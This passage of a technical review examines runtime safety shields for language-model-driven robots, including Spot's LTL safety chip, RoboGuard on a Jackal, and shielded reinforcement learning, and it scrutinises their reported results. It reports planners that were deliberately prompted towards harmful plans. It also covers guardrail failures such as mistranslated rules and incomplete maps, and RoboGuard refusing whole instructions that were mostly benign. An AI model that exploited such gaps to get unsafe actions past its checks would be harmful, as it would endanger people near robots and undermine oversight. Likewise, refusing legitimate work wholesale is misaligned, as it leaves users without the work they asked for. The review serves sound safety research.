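4. Software joins the formulas for all the rules with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
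5. The planner proposes an action. The monitor works out which facts the action would change, including facts that change on the way, and follows those changes through the automaton.
6. If the rules could no longer be satisfied afterwards, the monitor blocks the action. GPT-4 then receives the rules, the blocked action and the changed facts, and writes a short explanation.
7. The explanation goes into the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner proposes something else.

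GPT-4 is the translator, planner and explainer, but it never decides whether an action is allowed. A poor explanation can waste time, but it can't get an unsafe action past the automaton. In an earlier workshop version, tested only in simulation, Yang and colleagues report that the system failed a task only when the planner never proposed a safe action, so the fallback is to do nothing.

### Delivering a book under ten rules

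The paper's appendix follows one of Spot's errands, delivering a book to the bookshelf, from start to finish. The prompt includes a five-step sample plan: walk to the bedside table, find the book, grab it, walk to the bookshelf and put it there. The ten rules involve 12 true-or-false facts, such as "the robot is at the statue" or "the mail is on the office table". The monitor blocked four proposals.

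| Blocked proposal | Reason | What the planner did next |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the bedside table | The robot must visit the bookshelf first | Walked to the bookshelf, then to the bedside table, and found the book |
| Grab the book | The coffee machine must be on first | Walked to the machine, touched it, came back, grabbed the book and put it on the bookshelf |
| Stop | Once the book is on the shelf, the robot must put the mail on the office table and visit the television | Fetched and delivered the mail, visited the television and returned to its starting point |
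| Stop | The robot had been in the hallway, so it must visit the statue | Walked to the statue and stopped |

The errand took 17 actions instead of five. The last correction shows why the monitor has to track facts between actions. The planner never proposed going to the hallway, but the walk to the bedside table led through it.

Five of the ten rules forbid something, such as picking up the phone or visiting the hallway more than three times. The other five require the robot to do something eventually, such as visit the statue, so they aren't safety rules in the strict sense. The monitor enforces them by treating "stop" as an action and blocking it until every requirement is met, but it sets no deadline. If a rule required the stove to be switched off eventually, a robot could leave it on for two days before switching it off and still comply.

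The coffee machine illustrates the labelling problem. The formula requires the machine to be switched on, but the planner's action was "touch coffee machine". The monitor then allowed the robot to grab the book, so the software must have counted the touch as switching the machine on. If it did so without checking the machine, a touch that missed the button would have had the same effect on the automaton.

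### Results in simulation

Yang and colleagues first tested the system in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks with one to five rules each. In the Four Room task set, the rules concern only visits to four rooms, such as the order of the visits. The Mobile Manipulation set adds rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

| Planner | Four Room: safe | Four Room: task done | Mobile Manipulation: safe | Mobile Manipulation: task done |
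|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in English | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| The same, with English reworded by experts | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Safety chip, translations unchecked | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, translations checked | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Yang and colleagues don't report how many runs each percentage is based on. Every percentage in the table is even, which suggests 50 runs, perhaps ten tasks at five rule counts.

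The difference between the last two rows shows how much the expert check matters. Without the check, one run in six in the set with the simpler rules broke a rule because the automaton, though working, was enforcing the wrong formula. Mistranslated rules also made tasks fail, since they can forbid a harmless step. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes the chip's constraints as verifiable by humans and checkable by machines, but a person must be able to read LTL to verify them. Accurate translation matters even more for a system like the one in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), where a language model writes the rules at run time.

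The 100% result is less surprising than it looks because the monitor and the evaluation both use an automaton for the same rules. Yang and colleagues count a violation when the run enters an invalid state, and the monitor blocks such states in advance. In VirtualHome, the monitor also reads the facts directly from the simulator. If the formulas and facts are correct, any result below 100% would point to a fault in the software or in its predictions of what an action does.

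In the comparison with English rules, each prompt contained a complete action sequence for the task, and copying it would often break the rules. Some of the unshielded violations may therefore come from copying rather than from an inability to reason about rules.

### Results on Spot

For the physical test, Yang and colleagues set up an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks and stored them in a map Spot had scanned. They defined two tasks with ten rules each, applied more and more of them, and ran each task twice. Besides the planner that read the rules in English, they tested Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a whole Python program for the errand in advance.

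| Planner on Spot | Safe | Task done |
|---|---|---|
| Safety chip | 100% | 98% |
| Rules in English | 34% | 98% |
| Code as Policies | 55% | 53% |

The paper doesn't state the total number of runs. Two tasks, ten rule counts and two repetitions would make 40 runs per planner. Most of the percentages fit that total, since 22 of 40 is 55%, 21 of 40 rounds to 53%, and 39 of 40 rounds to 98%. The separate results for Code as Policies with short and long rule lists also fit. It was safe in 70% of runs with few rules and 40% of runs with more than five, which makes 14 + 8 = 22 safe runs if each group had 20 runs.

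The 34% safety rate for the planner with English rules isn't possible with 40 runs, since 13 safe runs would be 32.5% and 14 would be 35%. It also doesn't match the planner's other results. The planner was safe in 75% of runs with few rules and in none with more than five, which would average 37.5% over two equal groups. Either this planner had a different number of runs or one of its figures is wrong. The discrepancy hardly matters because 34% is so far below 100%.

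The 40 runs also amount to fewer than 40 independent tests. Yang and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so the two repetitions probably produced nearly the same plan. The longer rule lists also presumably contained the shorter ones. The evidence is closer to two errands at ten levels of difficulty than to 40 separate errands, and any confidence bound should allow for that.

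In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task, so the robot could stay safe only by abandoning the task. Both unshielded planners continued with the task and broke rules, while the system with the safety chip aborted without reaching an unsafe state. This ability is useful in a robot that takes instructions from untrained people.

The shielded planner received a specific error message after each mistake and could try again, while the others had no such feedback on rule violations. A comparison with a planner that had the rules in English and a second language model to check its steps would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the automaton, since that planner would also get several attempts. The checker might have closed part of the gap, though it could miss a violation that an automaton with correct facts would catch.

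### Rules over named actions

Yang and colleagues say they assumed that the rules were translated correctly and that nothing failed mechanically, because they wanted to test planning. They also gave all three planners access to the objects' states, and their method assumes that the monitor's facts and its predictions of each action's effects are perfect. The paper doesn't report how often Spot slipped, dropped something or lost track of its position. The physical runs show that the planning loop works with a real map and a real robot's skills, but they provide little evidence about the robot's motion or sensing.

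The rules are also limited by their vocabulary of seven predicates, which cover where the robot is and whether an object is switched on, open, grabbed, touched, on something or in something. None of them describes speed, force, distance or a person, so if Spot knocked over a child on the way to the bookshelf, the automaton would record only that it had arrived. The predicates don't cover falls or clumsy grasps either, and the safety chip relies on Spot's own controller to prevent them.

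*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documented the resulting gap in AI2-THOR, a household simulator with more detailed physics. One group of tasks required a robot to move a lit candle while keeping it at least half a metre from anything flammable. With GPT-5 as the planner, none of 100 runs both reached the goal and kept the rule. In the illustrated run, the movement controller carried the candle past a towel because it took the shortest path and had no information about fire. In another task, a plan to pick up a wine bottle and open an overhead cabinet looked harmless, but the robot hit something while opening the cabinet with the bottle in its hand.

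Moving safely requires different software. *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds* (2026) describes a planner that commands Spot's body velocity and detects obstacles with the robot's five depth cameras. In 22 consecutive runs, covering 392 metres in total, Spot crossed an area where five wheeled robots were moving. A household robot would need both this planner and the safety chip, because the chip does not handle these obstacles and the planner has no rule about coffee machines.

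### A monitor without an opponent

The safety chip uses an automaton but doesn't solve a safety game. Before allowing an action, it checks that the automaton would still have a path to a state where all the rules are satisfied. The check only shows that the path exists in the automaton, so the robot may be unable to follow it.

Suppose the hallway is the only connection between two halves of a flat, with the bedside table in the west and the statue in the east. The robot may visit the hallway three times, and after each visit it must eventually go to the statue. It starts in the east, crosses to the west, returns, and proposes crossing again. The automaton permits this third visit because nothing in the formula prevents "the robot is at the statue" from becoming true later. But once the robot is in the west, it would need a fourth visit to reach the statue. The monitor has to block both the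 walk to the statue and the request to stop, so the robot is stuck. A backward calculation on a map of the flat would have ruled out the third crossing.

Other people can also cause the robot to break a rule. For example, a rule might forbid the robot from holding the book while the coffee machine is off. If someone switches the machine off while Spot is carrying the book, the rule is broken even though the planner did nothing wrong. The safety chip checks only the planner's actions, whereas a safety game would include that person as the environment player and might forbid the robot from picking up the book at all.

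This omission matters little in an undisturbed room, because a robot that stands still can't break a prohibition like those in the book errand. But it means the experiment, like the one with the hot-dog arm, only partly meets the requirement that engineers compute the shield from a model.

### Tests with stronger language models

GPT-4 is now an old planner, and newer models might need less supervision. Zhan and colleagues ran the closest later test. They asked newer models for household plans in VirtualHome, with and without LTL rules in the prompt, and checked the plans against those rules. They also measured how often each model translated an English rule into a formula with exactly the right meaning.

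| Model | Safe plans, no rules in prompt | Safe plans, rules in English | Safe plans, rules in LTL | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71.8% | 73.9% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% | 84.5% |

These rates are well above GPT-4's 56% with English rules, but many of the rules here describe familiar hazards, such as putting a liquid next to electronics, which a model may avoid without any instruction. A model has no such advantage with a rule that requires visiting a statue after passing through a hallway. Even so, every model produced some unsafe plans after reading the rules, and the translation results suggest that the expert check was still necessary with the models of 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 28% on *SPOC* (2026), another planning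 benchmark with explicit safety constraints.

Enforcing rules from outside the model seems to depend much less on which model is used. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) restricts what a language model can generate so that its actions obey temporal rules, and reports 100% conformance with large and small models. *LogicGuard* (2025) pairs planners based on GPT-4.1 and o3-mini with a critic that uses temporal logic, but tests them in simulated environments. Nobody appears to have repeated the Spot experiment with a newer model.

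*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) derives a shield for a simulated four-legged robot from a game against the environment, which chooses the terrain, slope, obstacles and battery level. The rules include "never gallop on slippery terrain". Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans the movements and translates them into a 17-bit code for gait, speed and posture. When a command is unsafe, the shield replaces it immediately instead of requesting another.

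In 480 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, the autonomous planner broke the rules 560 times without the shield and never with it. Explanations like those on Spot reduced repeated unsafe proposals by about 59%, so the shield was still needed. The reported time of 3.6 milliseconds for the language model to translate a command is harder to believe, because models of that size normally take far longer to respond. A longer delay would matter on a real robot, because the terrain could change before the command arrived. Rodríguez and Sánchez describe the move to physical hardware as ongoing work.

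## A wheeled robot with a language-model planner

Before Spot set off, someone who knew LTL checked every formula, and whoever wrote the rules already knew the rooms and objects. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building has neither advantage. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, 2026), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues present RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write the formulas while the robot drives. It adapts a few general rules to what the robot has found so far. They tested it on a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot from Clearpath.

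The Jackal uses SPINE, a planner that Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024) designed for robots that have to map a place while working in it. The version used with RoboGuard relies on OpenAI's GPT-4o to assemble plans from a short list of actions, such as driving to a region, exploring around it or inspecting an object. SPINE already rejects steps with invalid syntax and destinations that the robot can't reach on its map, but a harmful plan can pass both checks.

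### From general rules to a formula

The robot's map is a graph with two kinds of nodes. Regions are places where the robot can drive, and objects are things it has detected, including people. A link between two regions means the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means the robot can reach the object from there. The graph serves as the abstraction and grows as the robot explores.

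A second copy of GPT-4o writes the safety rules. It receives the current graph as text, a description of the robot's actions, and three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. It isn't given the user's request, so a misleading request can't affect the rules the way it can affect the plan. For each general rule in turn, the model explains what the rule means on this map and then writes an LTL formula. Software then joins the formulas with "and".

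The true-or-false facts in these formulas are actions applied to items on the map. In one of the paper's examples, the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway, and the model writes

$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{person}) \;\wedge\; G\,\neg\,\text{inspect}(\text{drill}) \;\wedge\; G\big(\text{goto}(\text{doorway}) \rightarrow F\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{doorway})\big)$$

where $F$ means "at some later point". The first two parts forbid going to the person and inspecting the drill. The third is meant to stop the robot from blocking the doorway, and the model's explanation is that the robot must leave immediately after going there.

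That third formula is weaker than its explanation because $F$ sets no deadline and the facts describe actions rather than positions. If the robot drives to the doorway and then stops to ask the user a question, it is no longer carrying out "go to the doorway", so the formula holds even while the robot blocks the way. The paper presents the formula and its explanation as an example of good output. The mistake is minor here, but it is easy to miss when the explanation sounds sensible.

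### Accepting or replacing the plan

Standard software turns the joined formula into an automaton, which reads the proposed plan one action at a time. For the formula above, three states are enough: "clear", "doorway" for a robot whose last action took it there, and "broken". RoboGuard accepts a plan if it ends in "clear". Here are three invented plans:

| Proposed plan | States after each action | Result |
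|---|---|---|
| Hall, doorway, office | clear, doorway, clear | accepted |
| Hall, doorway | clear, doorway | rejected |
| Hall, person, office | clear, broken, broken | rejected |

RoboGuard adapts its method for handling rejected plans from *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), which deals with sets of formulas that can't all hold at once. Each formula has a reward, and the algorithm looks for the strategy with the highest total reward. RoboGuard uses only two formulas, one for safety and one for the proposed plan, and safety always takes priority.

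The algorithm in the 2025 version of the paper is simpler than this background suggests. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot keeps it. Otherwise, the algorithm replaces the plan with the safety formula, and the robot may do anything that satisfies the formula. If the formula contains only prohibitions, the robot can satisfy it by doing nothing. The algorithm has no step that saves the harmless part of a rejected plan, although the paper describes the result as following the user's preferences as far as safety allows. In the third plan above, for example, the robot could safely have visited the hall and the office.

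A later test suggests that this matters in practice. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard on 97 simulated household instructions, most of which combined harmless steps with a hazardous one. RoboGuard handled 16 correctly and let a harmful result through in 9. In the other 72, it refused the whole instruction or produced an incomplete or incorrect plan.

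### The theorem, premise by premise

RoboGuard's theorem is that the system always returns a safe plan, as judged by the generated rules, whatever the planner proposes. For a person standing near the robot to benefit from it, five premises have to hold:

1. **The formula expresses what the general rules require in this place.** Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on this. Nobody checks the formula before the automaton enforces it.
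2. **The map is complete and up to date.** A formula can't forbid approaching a person who isn't on the map. SPINE can also start from satellite images or the map of an earlier mission, and either may be out of date.
3. **The formula covers every action that could cause the harm.** In SPINE, the commands for mapping and exploring a region also drive the robot there. If a formula forbids only "go to the storeroom", the robot can still enter the storeroom to map it.
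4. **Each action has the expected result.** The 2013 method assumes a deterministic model, in which an action always leads to the same next state. If a person walks up to the robot, the robot has not carried out "go to the person", and the automaton registers nothing.
5. **At least one plan satisfies the formula.** If the model writes two rules that contradict each other, the automaton accepts no plan, and there is no safe one to return.

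The automaton accepts exactly the plans that satisfy the formula, and the robot carries out only accepted plans, so every plan it carries out satisfies the formula. This short proof is the most dependable part of the system. The first two premises are much less certain because they depend on a language model's judgement and a robot's perception.

RoboGuard also differs from a full shield on the fourth premise, which requires engineers to compute the shield from a model. It only partly meets this requirement because, like Spot's safety chip, it does not solve a safety game.

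### Simulation results

In this experiment, "simulation" means running the planner and RoboGuard on altered maps. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues randomly added and removed objects and regions on maps of a laboratory, an office floor and the outside of an office park, which together cover nearly 20,000 square metres. The runs tested whether RoboGuard would stop an unsafe plan, but not how a robot moves or what its sensors detect.

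The researchers prompted the planner towards harmful tasks. They tested 70 requests on each of three types of map, for 210 runs per test condition. In the main comparison, the share of runs with an unsafe plan fell from 92.3% without RoboGuard to 2.3% (about 5 runs) with it. In the hardest condition, the share with RoboGuard was 5.2% (about 11 runs). The robot also completed all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, so RoboGuard didn't reduce unsafe plans by refusing everything.

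The paper reports an unsafe rate of 0.1% with RoboGuard in the easiest condition, but a single unsafe run out of 210 would already be 0.5%. Either that condition had more than 210 runs or the figure is wrong. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main comparison.

The rule-writing model normally explains each rule step by step before writing its formula. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the unsafe rate on the office maps rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also raised the model's temperature from 0 to 0.5, the rate reached 25.7%. With the reasoning in place, the higher temperature made no difference.

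The percentages fit 3, 9 and 18 unsafe plans out of 70. The difference between 3 and 9 could partly be chance, but the difference between 3 and 18 is too large for that. Since the automaton enforces whatever formula it receives, the extra failures must come from worse formulas. In the example with the drill, the model without reasoning wrote a formula that left out the rule about the person. The same formula also banned the robot from going to the doorway at all, which could make a harmless task impossible.

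### Results on the Jackal

The physical robot carried a laser scanner and a camera that measures depth and colour. An onboard computer with a graphics card built the map during each run. In the *SPINE* experiments, which also used a Jackal, one program worked out where the robot could drive, another detected objects and a third wrote short descriptions of them. Everything ran on the robot except the planner's language model, which the robot reached over the internet.

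Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues gave the Jackal 35 harmful requests. When they just asked for the harmful tasks, the planner produced no unsafe plans, even without RoboGuard. When they deliberately prompted it towards those tasks, it produced an unsafe plan every time without RoboGuard, but none got through when RoboGuard was on. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, including finding the user a place to sit. RoboGuard did not interfere with that task as the robot explored and added people, desks and chairs to its map. The paper doesn't say how the runs were divided among the sites.

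The unshielded runs make this comparison useful because they show that deliberate prompting led the planner to produce unsafe plans. However, the 35 requests were seven tasks worded five ways each, so they are not 35 independent tests. The result also covers only the plans, not how close the Jackal came to anyone, which would depend on its motion and sensors.

In one run, the map contained no person at first, so the rule-writing model had no one to write a rule about, and RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person and added them to the map, the model wrote a rule against going to that person. The planner then proposed going to the person, and RoboGuard blocked the plan. A fixed list of rules about named objects, like the one on Spot, could not have included this person. But the protection began only when the robot detected the person, so it would not have protected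 anyone the camera missed.

RoboGuard did better on the robot than in simulation, which is unusual for a safety system. The researchers attribute this to being able to make the simulated scenarios increasingly difficult, whereas the real sites, though large and cluttered, were fixed. This is plausible, since the simulated maps included random changes. However, none in 35 on the robot may not be a real improvement on 2.3% in simulation.

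Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate, current map, and that a badly wrong one would lead to wrong rules. They also say LTL may be the wrong language where continuous motion is critical to safety. "Don't go to the person", for example, doesn't specify a speed or braking distance. They suggest using a more suitable language in such cases, since the two-stage design doesn't depend on LTL. It is also uncertain how well RoboGuard would handle larger rule sets, because the experiments used only three general rules, and each additional one gives the model another formula to get wrong and another chance of a contradiction.

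### Tests by other researchers

Later tests, all in simulation, found more failures. Taheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoboGuard's own 70 harmful requests. Four (5.7%) led to unsafe plans, and seven (10%) did in a harder condition. The rate was also 10% when they replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They traced every harmful plan that got through to an incorrect formula, as one would expect from the theorem.

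One of these errors was a small mistake in a kitchen where leaving the oven on was a fire hazard. The model wrote $G\,\neg\,\text{switchoff}(\text{oven})$, which forbids the robot from ever switching the oven off. The automaton enforced this formula correctly and accepted the dangerous plan.

RoboGuard did much worse on tasks unlike those its designers had in mind. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 230 commands for robots that carry things, move around and assist people. RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe commands and only 74.7% of the safe ones. In a household simulator, it accepted 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. Many of these hazards came from missing information or from what might happen after the robot had finished. For instance, bringing someone a bottle breaks no obvious rule, but it may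 be dangerous if nobody knows what the bottle contains. Obi and colleagues, like Taheri and colleagues, were comparing RoboGuard with a system of their own, so neither group was neutral.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had no competing system in its comparison. In the paper's household simulator, RoboGuard cut the average rate of harmful outcomes from 47.7% to 23.9%. Writing the rules took an average of 7.6 seconds per task, and safe tasks took 2.8 times as long overall as they did without RoboGuard. In 7.6 seconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 10 metres. Rules written this slowly are still useful for checking a plan before the robot sets off, but they can't protect a person who steps out in front of a moving robot.

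RoboGuard's developers now argue for several layers of protection. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an article from their robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, co-author Hamed Hassani says that "safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". Taheri and colleagues propose an alternative that runs several language-model checks in a row, and it let no harmful plan through in their tests. But it has no automaton, so even the final decision on whether a plan obeys the rules depends on a language model.

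### Rules with a place and a distance

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a newer system from the same laboratory that writes rules directly from camera images. A model that processes both images and text describes safe and unsafe areas of the scene, such as "on the floor" or "around the wet-floor sign". Other software finds these areas in the image and uses depth measurements to map them onto a grid of 20-centimetre cells. A control barrier function, like the one on the hot-dog robots, then keeps the robot out of the unsafe cells.

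CORE doesn't need a map in advance, and its rules apply to the robot's motion rather than to named actions. This addresses part of RoboGuard's difficulty with dynamics. However, CORE doesn't use an automaton, so it can't enforce a rule about the order of events.

CORE succeeded in 57 of 60 simulated runs and 26 of 30 runs on a physical Spot. In 15 of the physical runs, the controller steered towards an area that the robot should have avoided, and CORE prevented this in 13. Most of the failures on Spot occurred because the software misidentified something or mislocated an unsafe area. RoboGuard's hardware test was less sensitive to such errors because RoboGuard could block a plan to approach a person as long as that person was on its map, whereas CORE had to locate the edge of the unsafe area.

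## The demonstrations beside the simulation results

The table compares the six hardware cases. Its last row shows whether each case meets the four tests for a hardware demonstration: the rule is a safety automaton or an equivalent finite safe set, engineers computed the shield from a model, the controller is unverified, and the machine is physical. The table uses the hot-dog robots as its example of robot arms because the surgical arm had no safety rule to break.

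| | WiFi car | Race car | Quadrotor | Hot-dog robots | Spot | Jackal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | One-tenth-scale car following another | One-tenth-scale racing car | Drone with four rotors | Jaco arm and Baxter robot | Four-legged robot | Four-wheeled robot |
| Safety rule | Stay at least 0.2 m from the leader | Stay on the track | Stay within 0.5 m of a moving target for one minute | Keep the gripper out of regions that change with the recipe | Up to ten rules about visits and objects | Rules that a language model writes from three general ones |
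| Abstraction | Distance bins of unreported number and width; delays of 0 to 2 steps of 0.1 s | 2.5 cm cells and 41 headings, or 65,600 states per square metre | 2,000 cells per axis, each 2 cm by 2 cm/s | Automata with 22 and 8 states; no grid | Automaton over 23 named objects and landmarks; no grid | Graph of regions and objects that grows during the run |
| Source of position and labels | Laser rangefinder | Laser scans and a map of the track | Motion-capture cameras | Motion-capture cameras and a webcam | Scanned map; software tracks object states | Laser scanner, depth camera and object detector |
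| Setting | University WiFi network | One mapped track | Laboratory | Staged kitchen and serving area | Indoor space arranged for the test | Large, cluttered real sites |
| Shielded runs | Number and length not reported | One session of about 800 steps (80 s of driving) | One minute each; number not reported | One full run described | Probably 40; length not reported | 35 harmful requests and 10 safe tasks; length not reported |
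| Result without the shield | Came too close | Not tested with the untrained policy | Broke the rule | Not tested on the robots | 34% of runs safe with the rules in the prompt | Unsafe plan every time under deliberate prompting |
| Violations with the shield | None in the recorded drives | No crashes | None | Not reported | None | No unsafe plans accepted |
| Tests passed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3, and one in part | 3, and one in part | 3, and one in part |

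Nobody reported a violation with the shield on, but the experiments defined violations differently, so adding up their results would not give a meaningful safety record. On the WiFi car and the quadrotor, a violation is a distance beyond a limit. On the race car it is a crash, on Spot a forbidden sequence of named actions, and on the Jackal an unsafe plan that gets past the check.

The three machines that pass all four tests have models that use numbers such as distances, speeds and headings, and each enforces a simple rule about where the machine may be. The other three have models that consist mostly of names, such as those of places, objects and recipe stages, and their rules concern the order of events. No experiment combined a long rule about order with a fine model of motion in a single game. The quadrotor came closest, but the rule for its north axis goes back only two steps.

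### Shields with an opponent and monitors without one

Of the six teams, only Zhong and colleagues computed their shield against an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. The WiFi car's shield also looks ahead, but its leader and network follow fixed probabilities, so the modeled leader may slow down at a bad moment by chance but does not do so deliberately every time. The race car's model contains no other player.

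The hot-dog robots, Spot and the Jackal have monitors, which check the next action or plan but don't compute what the surroundings could force later. The invented race car that needs 0.8 metres to turn away from a wall shows why this can matter. Suppose it is heading straight for the wall from half a metre away. If it turns as tightly as it can, it will still be on the track after the next step, so a monitor allows the turn, but the car will hit the wall one step later whatever it does.

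A robot that can always stop safely has no such states, so a monitor is enough. The hot-dog robots, Spot and the Jackal could always stop safely, at least for rules that forbid something. The WiFi car probably could too, because its model brakes instantly, unless the leader could reverse. The race car and the quadrotor couldn't stay safe by standing still, so only they clearly test the backward calculation. Only the quadrotor tested it against an opponent, which may have been a virtual vehicle.

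### How coarse the grids are

Discrete abstractions grow explosively as engineers add detail. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) names this growth as one of the main weaknesses of such abstractions. Coarse cells are the obvious way to limit it, so one might expect the hardware demonstrations to have used them.

The race car's grid is fine in position but somewhat coarse in heading. Its cells are 2.5 centimetres wide, so the car, which is 31 centimetres wide, spans about 12 of them. Rounding the position causes an error of at most 1.25 centimetres along each axis. Each heading segment covers almost 9 degrees, so rounding can change the heading by up to 4.4 degrees. The shield predicts 0.2 seconds ahead, during which the car travels 0.4 metres, so this error can move the predicted position sideways by about 3 centimetres.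 A finer grid of headings would therefore have helped more than smaller cells.

The quadrotor's grid isn't coarse either. Its cells are 2 centimetres wide and the limit is 50 centimetres. Zhong and colleagues calculated that rounding reduces the permitted distance by 6.7 centimetres, or 13% of the limit.

Settling the question for the WiFi car requires knowing the width of its distance bins. Its time steps are fairly coarse, because at 1 metre per second a car covers 10 centimetres in one step, half the minimum distance.

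The automata for Spot, the Jackal and the hot-dog robots have no grid of positions, and their abstractions are far coarser than any of these grids. In Spot's automaton, for example, the robot is either at the bookshelf or not.

A coarse abstraction can still be safe. In a simulated driving test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car learned to drive around a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so its tightest turn had a radius of about 23 pixels. Sixty pixels therefore left plenty of room to turn, and the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

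Cell width is also a poor measure of how well a grid fits the machine. The race car and the quadrotor have cells of almost the same size, but only the quadrotor's grid has an error bound, so the quadrotor is the stronger demonstration of an abstraction.

### The simulation record

In their other experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues used two worlds that were already grids. In a 9-by-9 world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15-by-9 world, the robot had to avoid the walls and another robot that circled the centre.

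Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the 9-by-9 world and 0.6 seconds for the 15-by-9 world. The smaller world probably took longer because its bomb rule requires the automaton to count steps.

The shielded robots broke no rules in either world. This was expected, because Alshiekh and colleagues computed both shields from an exact model of the grid. The simulator couldn't do anything the model left out, so these experiments checked the algorithm and the software but not the abstraction.

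The robots also generally learned faster with a shield, but how well they learned depended on how the shield handled corrections. In one version, the robot proposed a single action and the shield replaced it if it was unsafe. In another, the robot ranked three actions and the shield carried out the first safe one. In the 15-by-9 world, the robot found the best path only with the ranked list and no penalty for corrections, and otherwise settled on a worse one.

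The paper also describes a shield for a program playing *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing without any rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The program broke neither rule and scored about as well as it did without the shield. The shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the game's memory rather than from images, which gave it perfect labels that no physical robot has.

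The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues adds two experiments with delivery drones. In one, the drone shares a grid with a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone tries to collide with the first. The researchers trained the drone five times with the shield and five times without, each for about 120,000 steps. With the shield, the drone never collided and learned the task much faster than without it.

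The other experiment replaces the second drone with wind, which pushes the delivery drone off course with a probability of 5%. The shields look 20 steps ahead and allow a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% per decision. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. The 3% and 5% shields still let it fly between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls. The 0% shield made it fly around the buildings, which was safer but earned less reward. The drone learned fastest with the shields that allowed some risk.

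Researchers still test newer tools in small worlds. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrated their 2026 software in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In one where the robot can slip into lava, robots shielded with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had only a few accidents during training. The unshielded robot learned a reasonable route but kept having accidents until training ended. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an adaptive shield on a simulated mine pump and on *Seaquest*, a game also used in earlier work.

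*Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a shield that users can adjust while the robot is running, by adding rules or changing how strongly the shield interferes. The evaluation covers 383 combinations of robot and grid, with 100,000 steps for each, or about 38 million steps. However, the grids are only 5 to 13 cells wide because larger ones needed too much computing power, even on a machine with 32 processor cores and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The experiment measured how often the robot visited a required region and how much reward it collected, so the results provide little evidence about accidents.

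Other shields work in continuous spaces. Könighofer and colleagues list several, including one that divides the space into cells, one that computes reachable sets, and one whose formulas can contain statements about numbers as well as true-or-false facts. Kochdumper and colleagues tested the reachable-set method on a physical model car.

### Which claims hardware has tested

Hardware tests of the central claim, that a shielded machine doesn't break its rule, have been brief. The race car trained for 800 steps, and a quadrotor flight lasted 600. The simulated drone in the 2025 review trained with its shield for about 600,000 steps over five runs, which would be almost 17 hours of continuous driving at the race car's ten steps per second.

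The evidence is mixed on whether shields add little computation and barely affect performance. The computation is fast enough, taking about 4 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond step on the quadrotor. Spot completed 98% of its tasks with the safety chip, the same as without it, and the Jackal completed all ten of its safe tasks. The WiFi car performed moderately worse because it drove further behind its leader. But the quadrotor's shield rejected more than nine in ten of the actions the policy proposed, so it in effect replaced the policy.

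It is also hard to tell from a physical run whether a shield intervenes more than it needs to. A simulator can repeatedly return to the moment before an intervention and let the blocked action go ahead, but a team can't recreate that moment exactly with a physical robot, and trying might damage the robot.

The evidence that shields speed up learning comes from simulation. Among the hardware demonstrations, only the race car learned with a shield on the physical machine. Evans and colleagues did not train a second policy on that car without a shield for comparison, because it would have kept hitting the walls.

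The demonstrations also don't test shields on very large models. Könighofer and colleagues warn that real applications may need far more than the billions of states that current methods can handle. The quadrotor's larger game combines 2,000 cells with four good automaton states, for 8,000 in total. The race car's model was much larger. Its test laps were about 65 metres long, so if the track was 3 metres wide, the model had roughly 13 million states, which is still only about one-eightieth of a billion.

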